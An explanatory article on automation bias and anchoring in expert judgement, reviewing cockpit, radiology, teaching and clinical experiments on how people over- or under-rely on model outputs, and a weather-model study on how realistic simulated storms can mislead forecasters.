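# Automation bias and anchoring in expert judgement, and forming a view before consulting a model

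## What automation bias and anchoring are

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, either by favouring it over conflicting evidence or by using it in place of other available evidence. Anchoring is the tendency for a value or hypothesis seen early to influence later judgements. Both can affect an expert who consults a model. A model here is any system that produces an output for the expert to use, such as a physical simulation (a weather model, for example), a statistical or machine-learning predictor, or a language model.

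Psychologists first described automation bias in aircraft cockpits. In one of the plainest examples, pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the researchers reminded them that they had five indicators of an engine fire besides the main alerting screen. In flight, the screen displayed a false fire alert, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

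The pilots made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output. An omission error means missing something because the system did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan.

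Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called under-reliance "disuse" in 1997. Later researchers have studied it as algorithm aversion, the habit of avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms human judgement. A remedy for over-reliance can easily cause under-reliance, so a fair test has to count both kinds of error.

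Complacency, a related concept, means failing to monitor. Researchers measure it by comparing how well people detect malfunctions under automation and under manual control. A pilot who stops scanning the gauges because the autopilot has worked for hours is complacent. If the pilot instead reads the gauges, sees that they contradict an alert and obeys the alert anyway, the error is automation bias without complacency. In practice the two overlap, especially in omission errors, where operators miss an event because they have stopped looking.

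### The cockpit experiments

Much of the early work on automation bias came from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. In a 1992 experiment, Mosier and her co-workers gave pilots an engine-fire scenario in which an automated checklist advised them to shut down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots followed that advice, while 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

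An experiment needs a group without automation to show how many events people would have missed anyway. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with such a group. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a row of gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

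Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt on six that needed a response, and gave a wrong directive on another six. The 12 failures were planted errors, which are wrong outputs inserted to see whether people catch them.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no directives given |
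| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student in the aided group followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. Blind faith in the aid does not explain this, because the students on average estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94% both for announcing events and for giving correct directives. They still followed the aid over instruments they knew to be accurate.

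The last two rows of the table matter as much as the first two, because students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the twelve where it failed. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, the gain would disappear once the aid failed on roughly one event in five, though frequent failures would probably teach them to check more. Automation bias is hard to see from inside a workplace because a team can improve on average while making a kind of mistake it never made before.

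Skitka's group tested whether a second crew member would reduce omission and commission errors, using 144 students in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. They also varied the training and, for half the participants, added the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen. Participants made on average 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each. Neither the second crew member nor the on-screen prompt made a difference. Students told that they *must* verify every directive did not do reliably better than students told only that they could. The only intervention that helped was teaching a third group what omission and commission errors are and how people come to make them. This group made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training, but no fewer omission errors.

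The participants were undergraduates doing a simplified task for course credit, so their error rates should not be applied to airline crews. The design's great strength is that the instruments were infallible and the participants knew it, so following the aid when it contradicted the instruments could not be reasonable. Few experts outside a laboratory have evidence that good, which makes the concept of automation bias harder to apply to them.

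### Evidence not consulted and evidence overridden

A student may press the wrong button because they never looked at the gauge, or because they looked and deferred to the aid, and a count of wrong presses cannot separate the two. Jovchevski and colleagues, writing as philosophers of technology, distinguish these cases. In weak automation bias, the user follows the output without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. They regard this as a kind of negligence, close to complacency. In strong automation bias, the user knows of the contrary evidence and follows the output anyway. They call this epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from.

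On their account, evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise the role demands could recognise the contradiction with proper effort. A reading that nobody could reach in the time allowed does not count. An operator who errs under an impossible workload, or without access to contrary evidence, has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by David Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. On simple cases, incorrect advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The experimenters attributed the commission errors partly to students looking up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

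A study by Rosbach and colleagues illustrates the strong form of automation bias. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a pathologist adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted his or her own independent assessment. Of these switches, 29 replaced a wrong assessment with a right one, and 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, did the reverse. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

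Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is well placed when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the user is. They are answering the objection that deference need not be bias, since an expert who is unsure of a reading and has seen the system do well before may be rational to defer to it. In their example, a loan officer judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few people with such incomes, but he defers anyway because the system is usually accurate. His self-doubt does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to discount the output in this case.

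The answer is convincing for the loan officer and less so for the pathologists. Anyone who follows a good system will sometimes make errors by following it, so looking only at the harmful switches doesn't distinguish bad luck from bias. A better test is whether deferring helped more often than it hurt across all the cases where the expert disagreed with the system and then deferred to it. For the pathologists, deferring hurt in 38 cases and helped in 29, but chance could account for a gap that small.

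A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues isolates the effect of the source more cleanly. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate with them, and then received advice. Among those who had privately concluded that the other player was very likely to refuse, 6% of a control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. This was a game and not a professional task, but it shows that the AI label led people to abandon a view they had already formed.

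### Anchoring

Anchoring does not require trust in the source. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in their 1974 *Science* paper, *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, and it stopped at 10 for some groups and at 65 for others. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the groups that saw 10 and 45% in the groups that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

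Professionals anchor too, at least in some conditions. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona inspect a house and value it using a thick packet of information. The listing price varied between packets. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and agents who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The gap between the average valuations was 41% of the gap between the listing prices.

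Anchoring has replicated well. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues reported strong anchoring in the Many Labs project, which repeated a set of classic psychology experiments in 36 samples. The evidence on property professionals is less uniform. In a 1997 experiment, Julian Diaz found that an earlier appraiser's valuation did not sway expert appraisers working in an area they knew. Familiarity may protect experts from anchoring, but experience does not reliably protect them from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues note that novices and veterans are both prone to it, and that studies disagree on which group is more so.

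A model's output can cause both anchoring and automation bias. An expert who sees the model's number or diagnosis early can anchor on it, and can also defer to it because the model has a reputation for accuracy. Warning the expert that the model is unreliable may lower trust in it but may not stop the anchoring, since the wheel influenced people who had no reason to trust it.

### Measuring the pull, and the order of work

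Researchers who study how people take advice express the pull as a fraction. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the initial judgement to the advice that the expert moves:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a forecaster expects 20 mm of rain, sees that a weather model gives 60 mm, and settles on 30 mm. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the forecaster ignored the model, 0.5 means they moved halfway to its figure, and 1 means they adopted it. The value is below 0 if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. If the advice equals the initial judgement, the fraction is undefined, and if the two are very close, a small revision can produce an extreme value.

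The measure shows how far an estimate moved, but not how accurate it was. A weight of 0.25 was too low if 60 mm of rain fell and too high if 20 mm fell. For judgements that are not numbers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, researchers instead count harmful and useful changes of answer.

Either method needs a record of the expert's initial judgement, meaning what they thought before seeing the model's output. Only a human-first workflow can provide this record. In that workflow, the expert records a judgement, then sees the output and may revise. For example, a radiologist might read a scan and write down a finding before opening the AI's report. In a model-first workflow, the expert sees the output before the raw evidence or together with it, as when a radiologist opens a scan on which the software has already marked suspicious areas.

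The case for the human-first order is that the expert examines the raw evidence (the scan, the patient, the station reports) rather than a model's rendering of it. An expert who has done this has at least consulted the contrary evidence, so weak automation bias is less likely, and the model's output cannot anchor a view the expert has already formed. Strong automation bias remains possible, as the pathologists' harmful switches show. The expert's own first view can also act as an anchor against good advice. Trials comparing the two orders have found effects in both directions.

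### Automation bias in AI policy

Concern about automation bias has spread from aviation to AI policy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, attributes harms to it that range from false legal accusations to death. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq War in 2003, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's automated classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed errors in some of its displays.

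The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It describes the bias as a tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, and cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can encourage this tendency and weaken critical thinking. This description is broader than Mosier and Skitka's because it doesn't require the user to have access to contrary evidence. It fits how many people now use language models, since they often have nothing at hand to check the answer against.

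## Why experts follow wrong output

Experts may start from the model's answer and adjust too little, look mainly for evidence that fits it, or stop paying attention to information the model never had. A long run of good outputs builds trust that carries over to the bad ones, and experts can be blamed for overruling a system that turns out to be right. They may also follow a model for the sensible reason that it is often more accurate than they are.

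### When following the model is rational

A Bayesian reasoner, who revises beliefs in proportion to the strength of the evidence, should move towards an accurate model's answer. Suppose a radiologist gives the right yes-or-no answer on 70% of scans, a model does so on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. The model alone is right on 25.5% of scans (0.85 × 0.30), and the radiologist alone is right on 10.5% (0.15 × 0.70). When they disagree, the model is therefore right 71% of the time. A radiologist who always switches to the model's answer will be wrong in 29% of disagreements but still be right more often than one who never switches.

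The result depends on the model's true accuracy and how clear the particular scan is. If the model's true accuracy is 58%, it is right in only 37% of disagreements, and switching to its answer does harm. If its accuracy is 85% but the radiologist has seen an unmistakable sign and is justifiably 95% sure, the model's chance of being right falls to 23%. Deference is bias when the radiologist defers more than the model's record and the evidence in the case justify.

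*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a way to test for misuse. It defines a signal's value as how much the signal would reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if they used it optimally. This value cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the signal. So if experts know how reliable a model is and still do worse on average with its output than without it, they are misusing it. The test does not apply to many experiments, because the researchers mislead participants about the model's accuracy or leave them to guess it.

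### Adjusting too little from the suggestion

A suggested number can keep professionals from giving the right answer even when that answer is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran an experiment with 1,339 serving teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five elements as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four elements were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI grader had, then asked all of them for their own grade.

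In the harsh version, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade when they thought the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.59 points when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label, after controlling for the teachers' background and location. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference.

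Most of the shortfall did not depend on the AI label. If nearly all the grades in the harsh version lay between 5 and 8, teachers moved a little over half the way to the fair grade when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and a little under half when it was labelled as the AI's. Anchoring probably explains much of the shortfall that both groups shared. How much is hard to know, because no group graded the work without a suggestion, and some teachers may think that four right answers out of five deserve a 7.

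In 2022 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues reported two experiments on what they called anchoring bias in AI-assisted decisions. Online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class while seeing a statistical model's prediction. In the first experiment, the researchers reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions and gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds to answer. Workers with more time disagreed more often with the reversed predictions, as one would expect if adjusting away from an anchor takes effort.

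Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that the data cannot establish anchoring bias. The researchers observed only whether a worker disagreed with the model, so a worker who starts from the model's answer and adjusts too little looks the same as one who decides to defer unless there is a clear reason not to. The researchers had also told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and had picked training examples to match, but its accuracy in the test was 58%. Collins argues that it was reasonable for the workers to start from the stated accuracy, and that using information is not a bias just because the information turns out to be bad. He adds that even real anchoring can be an efficient strategy, since every further adjustment takes time and thought.

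His objection is sound for yes-or-no answers, but researchers can use numerical answers to separate the two processes. An expert who adjusts too little gives a figure between their own view and the model's, while an expert who defers gives the model's exact figure. An average weight of advice of 0.5 could come from either pattern, so researchers need to look at the spread of individual answers.

### Gathering evidence that fits the suggestion

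An expert who accepts a model's output may then act in ways that produce evidence for it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, chose whether to give each one an unproven drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

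In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, effective drug | 89% | 56% |
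| Effectiveness rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Patients treated, useless drug | 78% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

With the effective drug, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group received the drug. The label would have seemed correct to a physician who noticed only who got better. To discover that it was wrong, the physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately among treated and untreated patients, but the typical physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

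That explanation does not cover the experiment with the useless drug, in which 70% of every group recovered whatever the physician did. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people overrate a treatment when treatment and recovery are both frequent, because the two often occur together. At the rates in the table, a typical physician would have seen about 16 treated recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients and about 8 among the others. The ratings also hardly differ between the two experiments, although one drug worked and the other did nothing.

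The physicians' belief in the labels is easier to defend than their belief in the drug. In the first experiment, they typically treated about 27 patients under one label and 17 under the other. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 14 percentage points in recovery between groups that small about a third of the time, so a physician could not rule out a modest difference from those cases alone. In the second experiment, a typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at much the same rate, which was fair reason to doubt that the drug had any effect.

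Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians' deference may have been appropriate. The physicians had no prior knowledge of the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been validated. Medical training also teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers argue, convincingly in the case of the useless drug, that the recoveries should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug, whatever they chose to do for each patient.

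### Attention drawn away from other information

A model's output can also lead experts to make less use of evidence the model never saw. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* (2026), a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The researchers compared each assessment with a benchmark based on full information. Without the AI, the history brought radiologists closer to the benchmark, and it helped most in the cases where it had the most to contribute. When the AI's prediction appeared beside the history, radiologists instead moved further from the benchmark in those cases.

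It is rational for the patient's history to lose some of its value once a radiologist has an AI prediction. If the image and the history are equally informative, each deserves half the weight. If the prediction then triples the precision of what the radiologist knows from the image, the history deserves only a quarter. The INSEAD researchers built a Bayesian model of this effect to calculate how much the value of the history should have fallen. The actual fall was about 2.6 times as large.

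The figure of 2.6 depends on how the researchers calibrated their model, and would change under different assumptions about the AI's precision. The reversal is harder to dismiss, because a radiologist who used both sources well would not do worst where the history mattered most. The radiologists remained active, but they gave less of their attention to the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction. The loss appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in all but the most skilled groups.

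An earlier experiment with a similar design seems to support the opposite conclusion. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also varied whether radiologists saw AI predictions and clinical history. The data cover 324 patients. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that in the two conditions without clinical history, 159 radiologists each read 15 X-rays with the AI and 15 without it. On average, clinical history improved the radiologists' performance but AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading.

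The two findings are compatible, because an expert can give a model's figure less weight than it deserves and still stop reading the patient's notes once the figure is on the screen. A single score for how much experts rely on AI would miss this, because it wouldn't measure how they use other sources, such as the notes.

The form of the advice can direct attention too. According to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, a study in the journal *Radiology* had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that the study's main worry is that doctors may rely too much on advice that points to a specific area of the image. A mark on the image draws the reader's attention to one area and, by implication, away from the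 rest. Realistic displays and fluent wording can similarly increase trust.

### Trust learned from a good record

An expert who has seen a model succeed many times has reason to check it less. If a model errs once in 100 cases, someone who checks every output makes 100 checks to find one mistake. Checking less becomes a problem when the model's accuracy drops and nothing signals the change, as can happen when a hospital starts using it on a different kind of patient.

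Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this situation in a 2023 mammography experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions attached. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. With a correct suggestion, the radiologists judged about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With a wrong one, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced, 24.8% in the middle group and 45.5% among the most experienced. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes the experiment among the main evidence on automation bias.

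Ten correct suggestions in a row are real evidence that a system is accurate. A radiologist who began with no idea of the system's accuracy and recognised all ten as correct could reasonably estimate it at about 92%, using a standard formula that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The true figure in the next 40 cases was 70%, so some of the over-reliance was a fair inference from a misleading sample. But the radiologists also had the mammogram in front of them each time. The most experienced got more than twice as many of the misleading cases right as the least experienced, which shows that the images held evidence against the suggestions that a skilled radiologist could find.

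The gap between 80% and 20% overstates the damage from wrong advice, because correct advice helped the radiologists reach 80%. The fair comparison is between the 20% and what the same radiologists would have scored on the same mammograms without any suggestion.

Experts who follow wrong output may not feel any less certain. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study from 2021, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, yet the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Many of them had just changed their minds to match the AI, so agreeing with it gave them less reason for confidence than a second opinion that confirmed their original view.

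### Blame and the cost of disagreeing

An expert can face more blame for overruling a model than for following it. If a doctor follows the output and it is wrong, responsibility falls partly on the system and whoever bought it. If the doctor overrules a correct warning, the record contains both the warning and the decision to ignore it. In one experiment, mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality when an AI had flagged it. An expert who expects this may follow a model they privately doubt. Better training in statistics would not change that, because following the model would be a rational response to the incentives, though bad for the patient.

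This mechanism has much less direct evidence than the others, because nobody in the experiments described above risked a lawsuit or a complaint. The closest finding comes from the Greek teachers. Goulas and colleagues asked them to rate the grader's ability, responsibility, intentions and fairness, and how well they understood its reasoning, then estimated how much of the AI label's effect in the harsh version passed through each rating. Perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%, which add up to more than 100% because the two overlap. On this reading, teachers let a harsh mark stand when they saw the AI as competent and answerable for its decision.

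This analysis is weak evidence because the teachers gave the ratings after entering their grades, and may partly have been justifying what they had already done. The same paper also found that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the human colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient versions, although the difference was smaller in the harsh one. Higher perceived competence therefore can't easily explain why they deferred to the AI.

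Disagreeing with a model also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this group accepted more wrong suggestions than the rest. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The workers were not experts, but professional software often requires extra work to disagree too. For example, a prescribing system may require a written reason from any doctor who overrides an alert.

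### Whether expertise protects

In medical image reading, experience often helps. Besides the mammography experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees diagnosed images, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis.

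| | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms judged correctly despite a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same scans with a false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Ear images: AI advice accepted after an initial disagreement | 79.7% | 84.0% | 65.8% |
| Ear images: final diagnosis correct when the clinician rejected the advice | 16.7% | 46.7% | 42.3% |

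False findings on the brain scans had a large effect on the least experienced readers and none on the most experienced. But the percentages behind this comparison each rest on only 30 readings, so a couple of unusual readers could have produced much of the pattern. In the ear study, professors rejected the AI's advice more often than trainees did, but they were right in only 42.3% of those cases, about as often as senior residents were when they rejected it.

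In the teacher experiment, by contrast, the AI label increased deference to the harsh grade among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, and those who rated themselves highly on technology. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because the differences between some of these groups could be due to chance. Even so, the result does not support the idea that technically confident staff make the best checkers. Sánchez likewise reports a trial in which incorrect model advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

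These results may differ because they measure different kinds of expertise. Years of reading scans help a radiologist independently recognise a wrong suggestion, but a doctorate or familiarity with software doesn't help a teacher work out that four correct answers out of five make an 8, which any of them could do. Years of practice may not be the best measure of skill either. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes 2024 research in which AI assistance helped some radiologists and interfered with others' performance, in ways the researchers could not yet fully explain.

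Attitudes to AI don't reliably predict who will follow wrong output either. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and that attitude predicted performance better than age or any other demographic factor. But Vinas and colleagues found that neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor the system's perceived reliability detectably affected how the physicians treated patients. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let an AI grade, yet they gave its harsh mark more weight than a colleague's.

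### Evidence that experts follow too little, or not at all

Collins argues that people more often rely on models too little than too much. In statistical prediction tasks the model is normally more accurate than the person, and people who adjust its forecasts tend to make them worse. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants could choose to use a model's forecasts. Participants who could change ten of the forecasts increased the error, and those who could adjust the forecasts by up to ten points made them no more accurate. Collins also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

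The meta-analysis is weaker support than it looks, because a pair can fall short of its better member either when the human overrules a good model or when a good human follows a bad one. The ear study gives clearer evidence for Collins. Clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they then accepted its recommendation, and in 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Over the whole study, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases the AI had agreed with the correct initial diagnosis, so deference to its recommendation cannot explain them.

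Under-reliance also appears outside image diagnosis. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs when they don't know how an AI produces its advice, compares its results with the radiology data of Agarwal and colleagues. In both, the advice moved people's beliefs in the right direction, but they still gave weight to their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2026) examines hospital cases in which radiologists overrode an AI to diagnose a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. In 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no embolism. Some of the overrides were probably mistakes, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots before the follow-up scan.

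These results limit what the earlier experiments can show. Experiments with planted errors show how people behave when a model is wrong, but using many planted errors makes deference look worse than it would be in ordinary use. The results don't invalidate those experiments, because the same radiologist can reject good advice on one scan and accept bad advice on the next.

Experts may also follow a model's output less in a busy clinic than in an experiment. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. About two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. It took their history and wrote a report for the specialist that suggested tests and possible diagnoses. A classifier trained to distinguish the specialists'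 own notes on these patients from their notes on the other patients did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote.

The trial is good evidence against wholesale copying, though its design discouraged copying by showing the report on the patient's phone. It is weak evidence about how doctors respond to wrong output, because the researchers planted no errors. If the reports were mostly right, doctors who followed them and doctors who ignored them would write similar notes. In the chatbot groups, the physician's note was missing for roughly a quarter to a third of the items the researchers compared, and specialists spent an average of only 15 seconds on each report. Yet 72 of the 111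 doctors called the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Those doctors evidently thought the suggestions had helped them decide, although this did not show in their notes.

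## Why realistic simulations and fluent answers are trusted too much

An expert who doesn't know a model's record may judge its output by how real it looks or how well it reads. This is risky because output can look real or read well and still be wrong. A simulation can show thunderstorms with the right shape, size and internal detail but put them in the wrong county or three hours too early. A language model can write a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

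Forecasters define skill as how much better a forecast matches what happened than a simple baseline does, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. Weather offers some of the clearest evidence on realism and skill, because forecasters can check every forecast within days. *Some Practical Considerations Regarding Horizontal Resolution* (Kain, Weiss and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a model that drew storms in more detail also forecast them better.

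### How a model draws a storm

Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between its points. When the points are more than about 10 km apart, the grid is too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms, so the model uses a separate formula to estimate their combined effect. A convection-allowing model has points about 4 km apart or closer and runs without that formula. It simulates warm air rising and overturning directly, and individual storms form, move and die out in the simulation. The grid is still coarse compared with a cloud, and some researchers argue that the spacing must approach 100 metres before a model can begin to resolve the turbulence inside a storm.

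Forecasters often view these storms as simulated radar reflectivity. A real radar sends out pulses and measures the echo from rain, snow and ice. The model has no radar, so software calculates how strong an echo its rain, snow and graupel (soft ice pellets) would return, and plots the result like a radar image:

reflectivity in dBZ = 10 × log₁₀(Z for rain + Z for snow + Z for graupel)

Each Z is the echo strength from one kind of particle. In the formulas Kain and colleagues used, Z is proportional to the amount of water or ice raised to the power 7/4, so where there is only rain, doubling it adds about 5 dBZ.

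Forecasters read radar every day, so they can quickly recognise a squall line or a rotating storm in a simulated radar image. The familiar format also makes a forecast look like a measurement. Kain and colleagues warn that the simulated image is only a surrogate for a real one. Many mixtures of rain and ice produce the same value, and a real radar beam climbs as it travels, while the simulated image stays 1 km above the ground. In their experiment, the simulated storms generally covered less of the radar map than the real ones, which alone would have suggested too little rain. The models actually produced too much, about twice the observed amount around midday.

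### The 4 km and 2 km forecasts

On weekdays for seven weeks in spring 2005, two research centres ran the same weather model over much of the United States, with the same physics and nearly the same starting conditions. One used points 4 km apart and 35 vertical levels, and the other used points 2 km apart and 51 levels. Halving the spacing takes at least ten times the computing power. Kain and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 to 30 hours ahead, which covered the next afternoon and evening.

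On 31 May, the forecasts from both versions ended with a line of storms running from eastern Kansas through Oklahoma into north-central Texas, with the bow shape that real squall lines often take. In reality, Kansas and Oklahoma had little storm activity, and a large bowed system was moving into central Texas. Two days later, both versions began very well, with an isolated rotating storm in north-eastern Colorado close to a real one. Within eight hours, both had also produced a storm system over Kansas that did not exist.

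The researchers measured the overlap across all the days with the equitable threat score, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Both versions scored just over 0.1 at best against the observed radar, and close to 0 for the most intense echoes. When the researchers scored the 4 km forecast against the 2 km forecast instead of the radar, the score reached almost 0.35. The two simulations shared their physics and starting data and matched each other far better than either matched the weather, so their agreement was poor evidence that a storm would appear where they showed one.

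The finer grid looked measurably more realistic. It produced two to three times as many separate storm features as the 4 km grid, and their sizes were distributed much like those on the observed radar. Yet when panels of six to ten forecasters and scientists rated the forecasts against observations on a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the two versions nearly the same average score. For the timing and location of the first storms, they preferred the 2 km version on 6 days and the 4 km version on 1, with 17 ties. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence of an advantage. Kain and colleagues concluded that the extra detail added little, if any, practical value for this purpose.

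The forecasts were still useful. Models often put rotating storms in the wrong place, but when they showed such storms anywhere in the region, forecasters could infer that the day's conditions could produce them. The forecasts were more reliable for regions than for individual storms, which is where the models had added detail.

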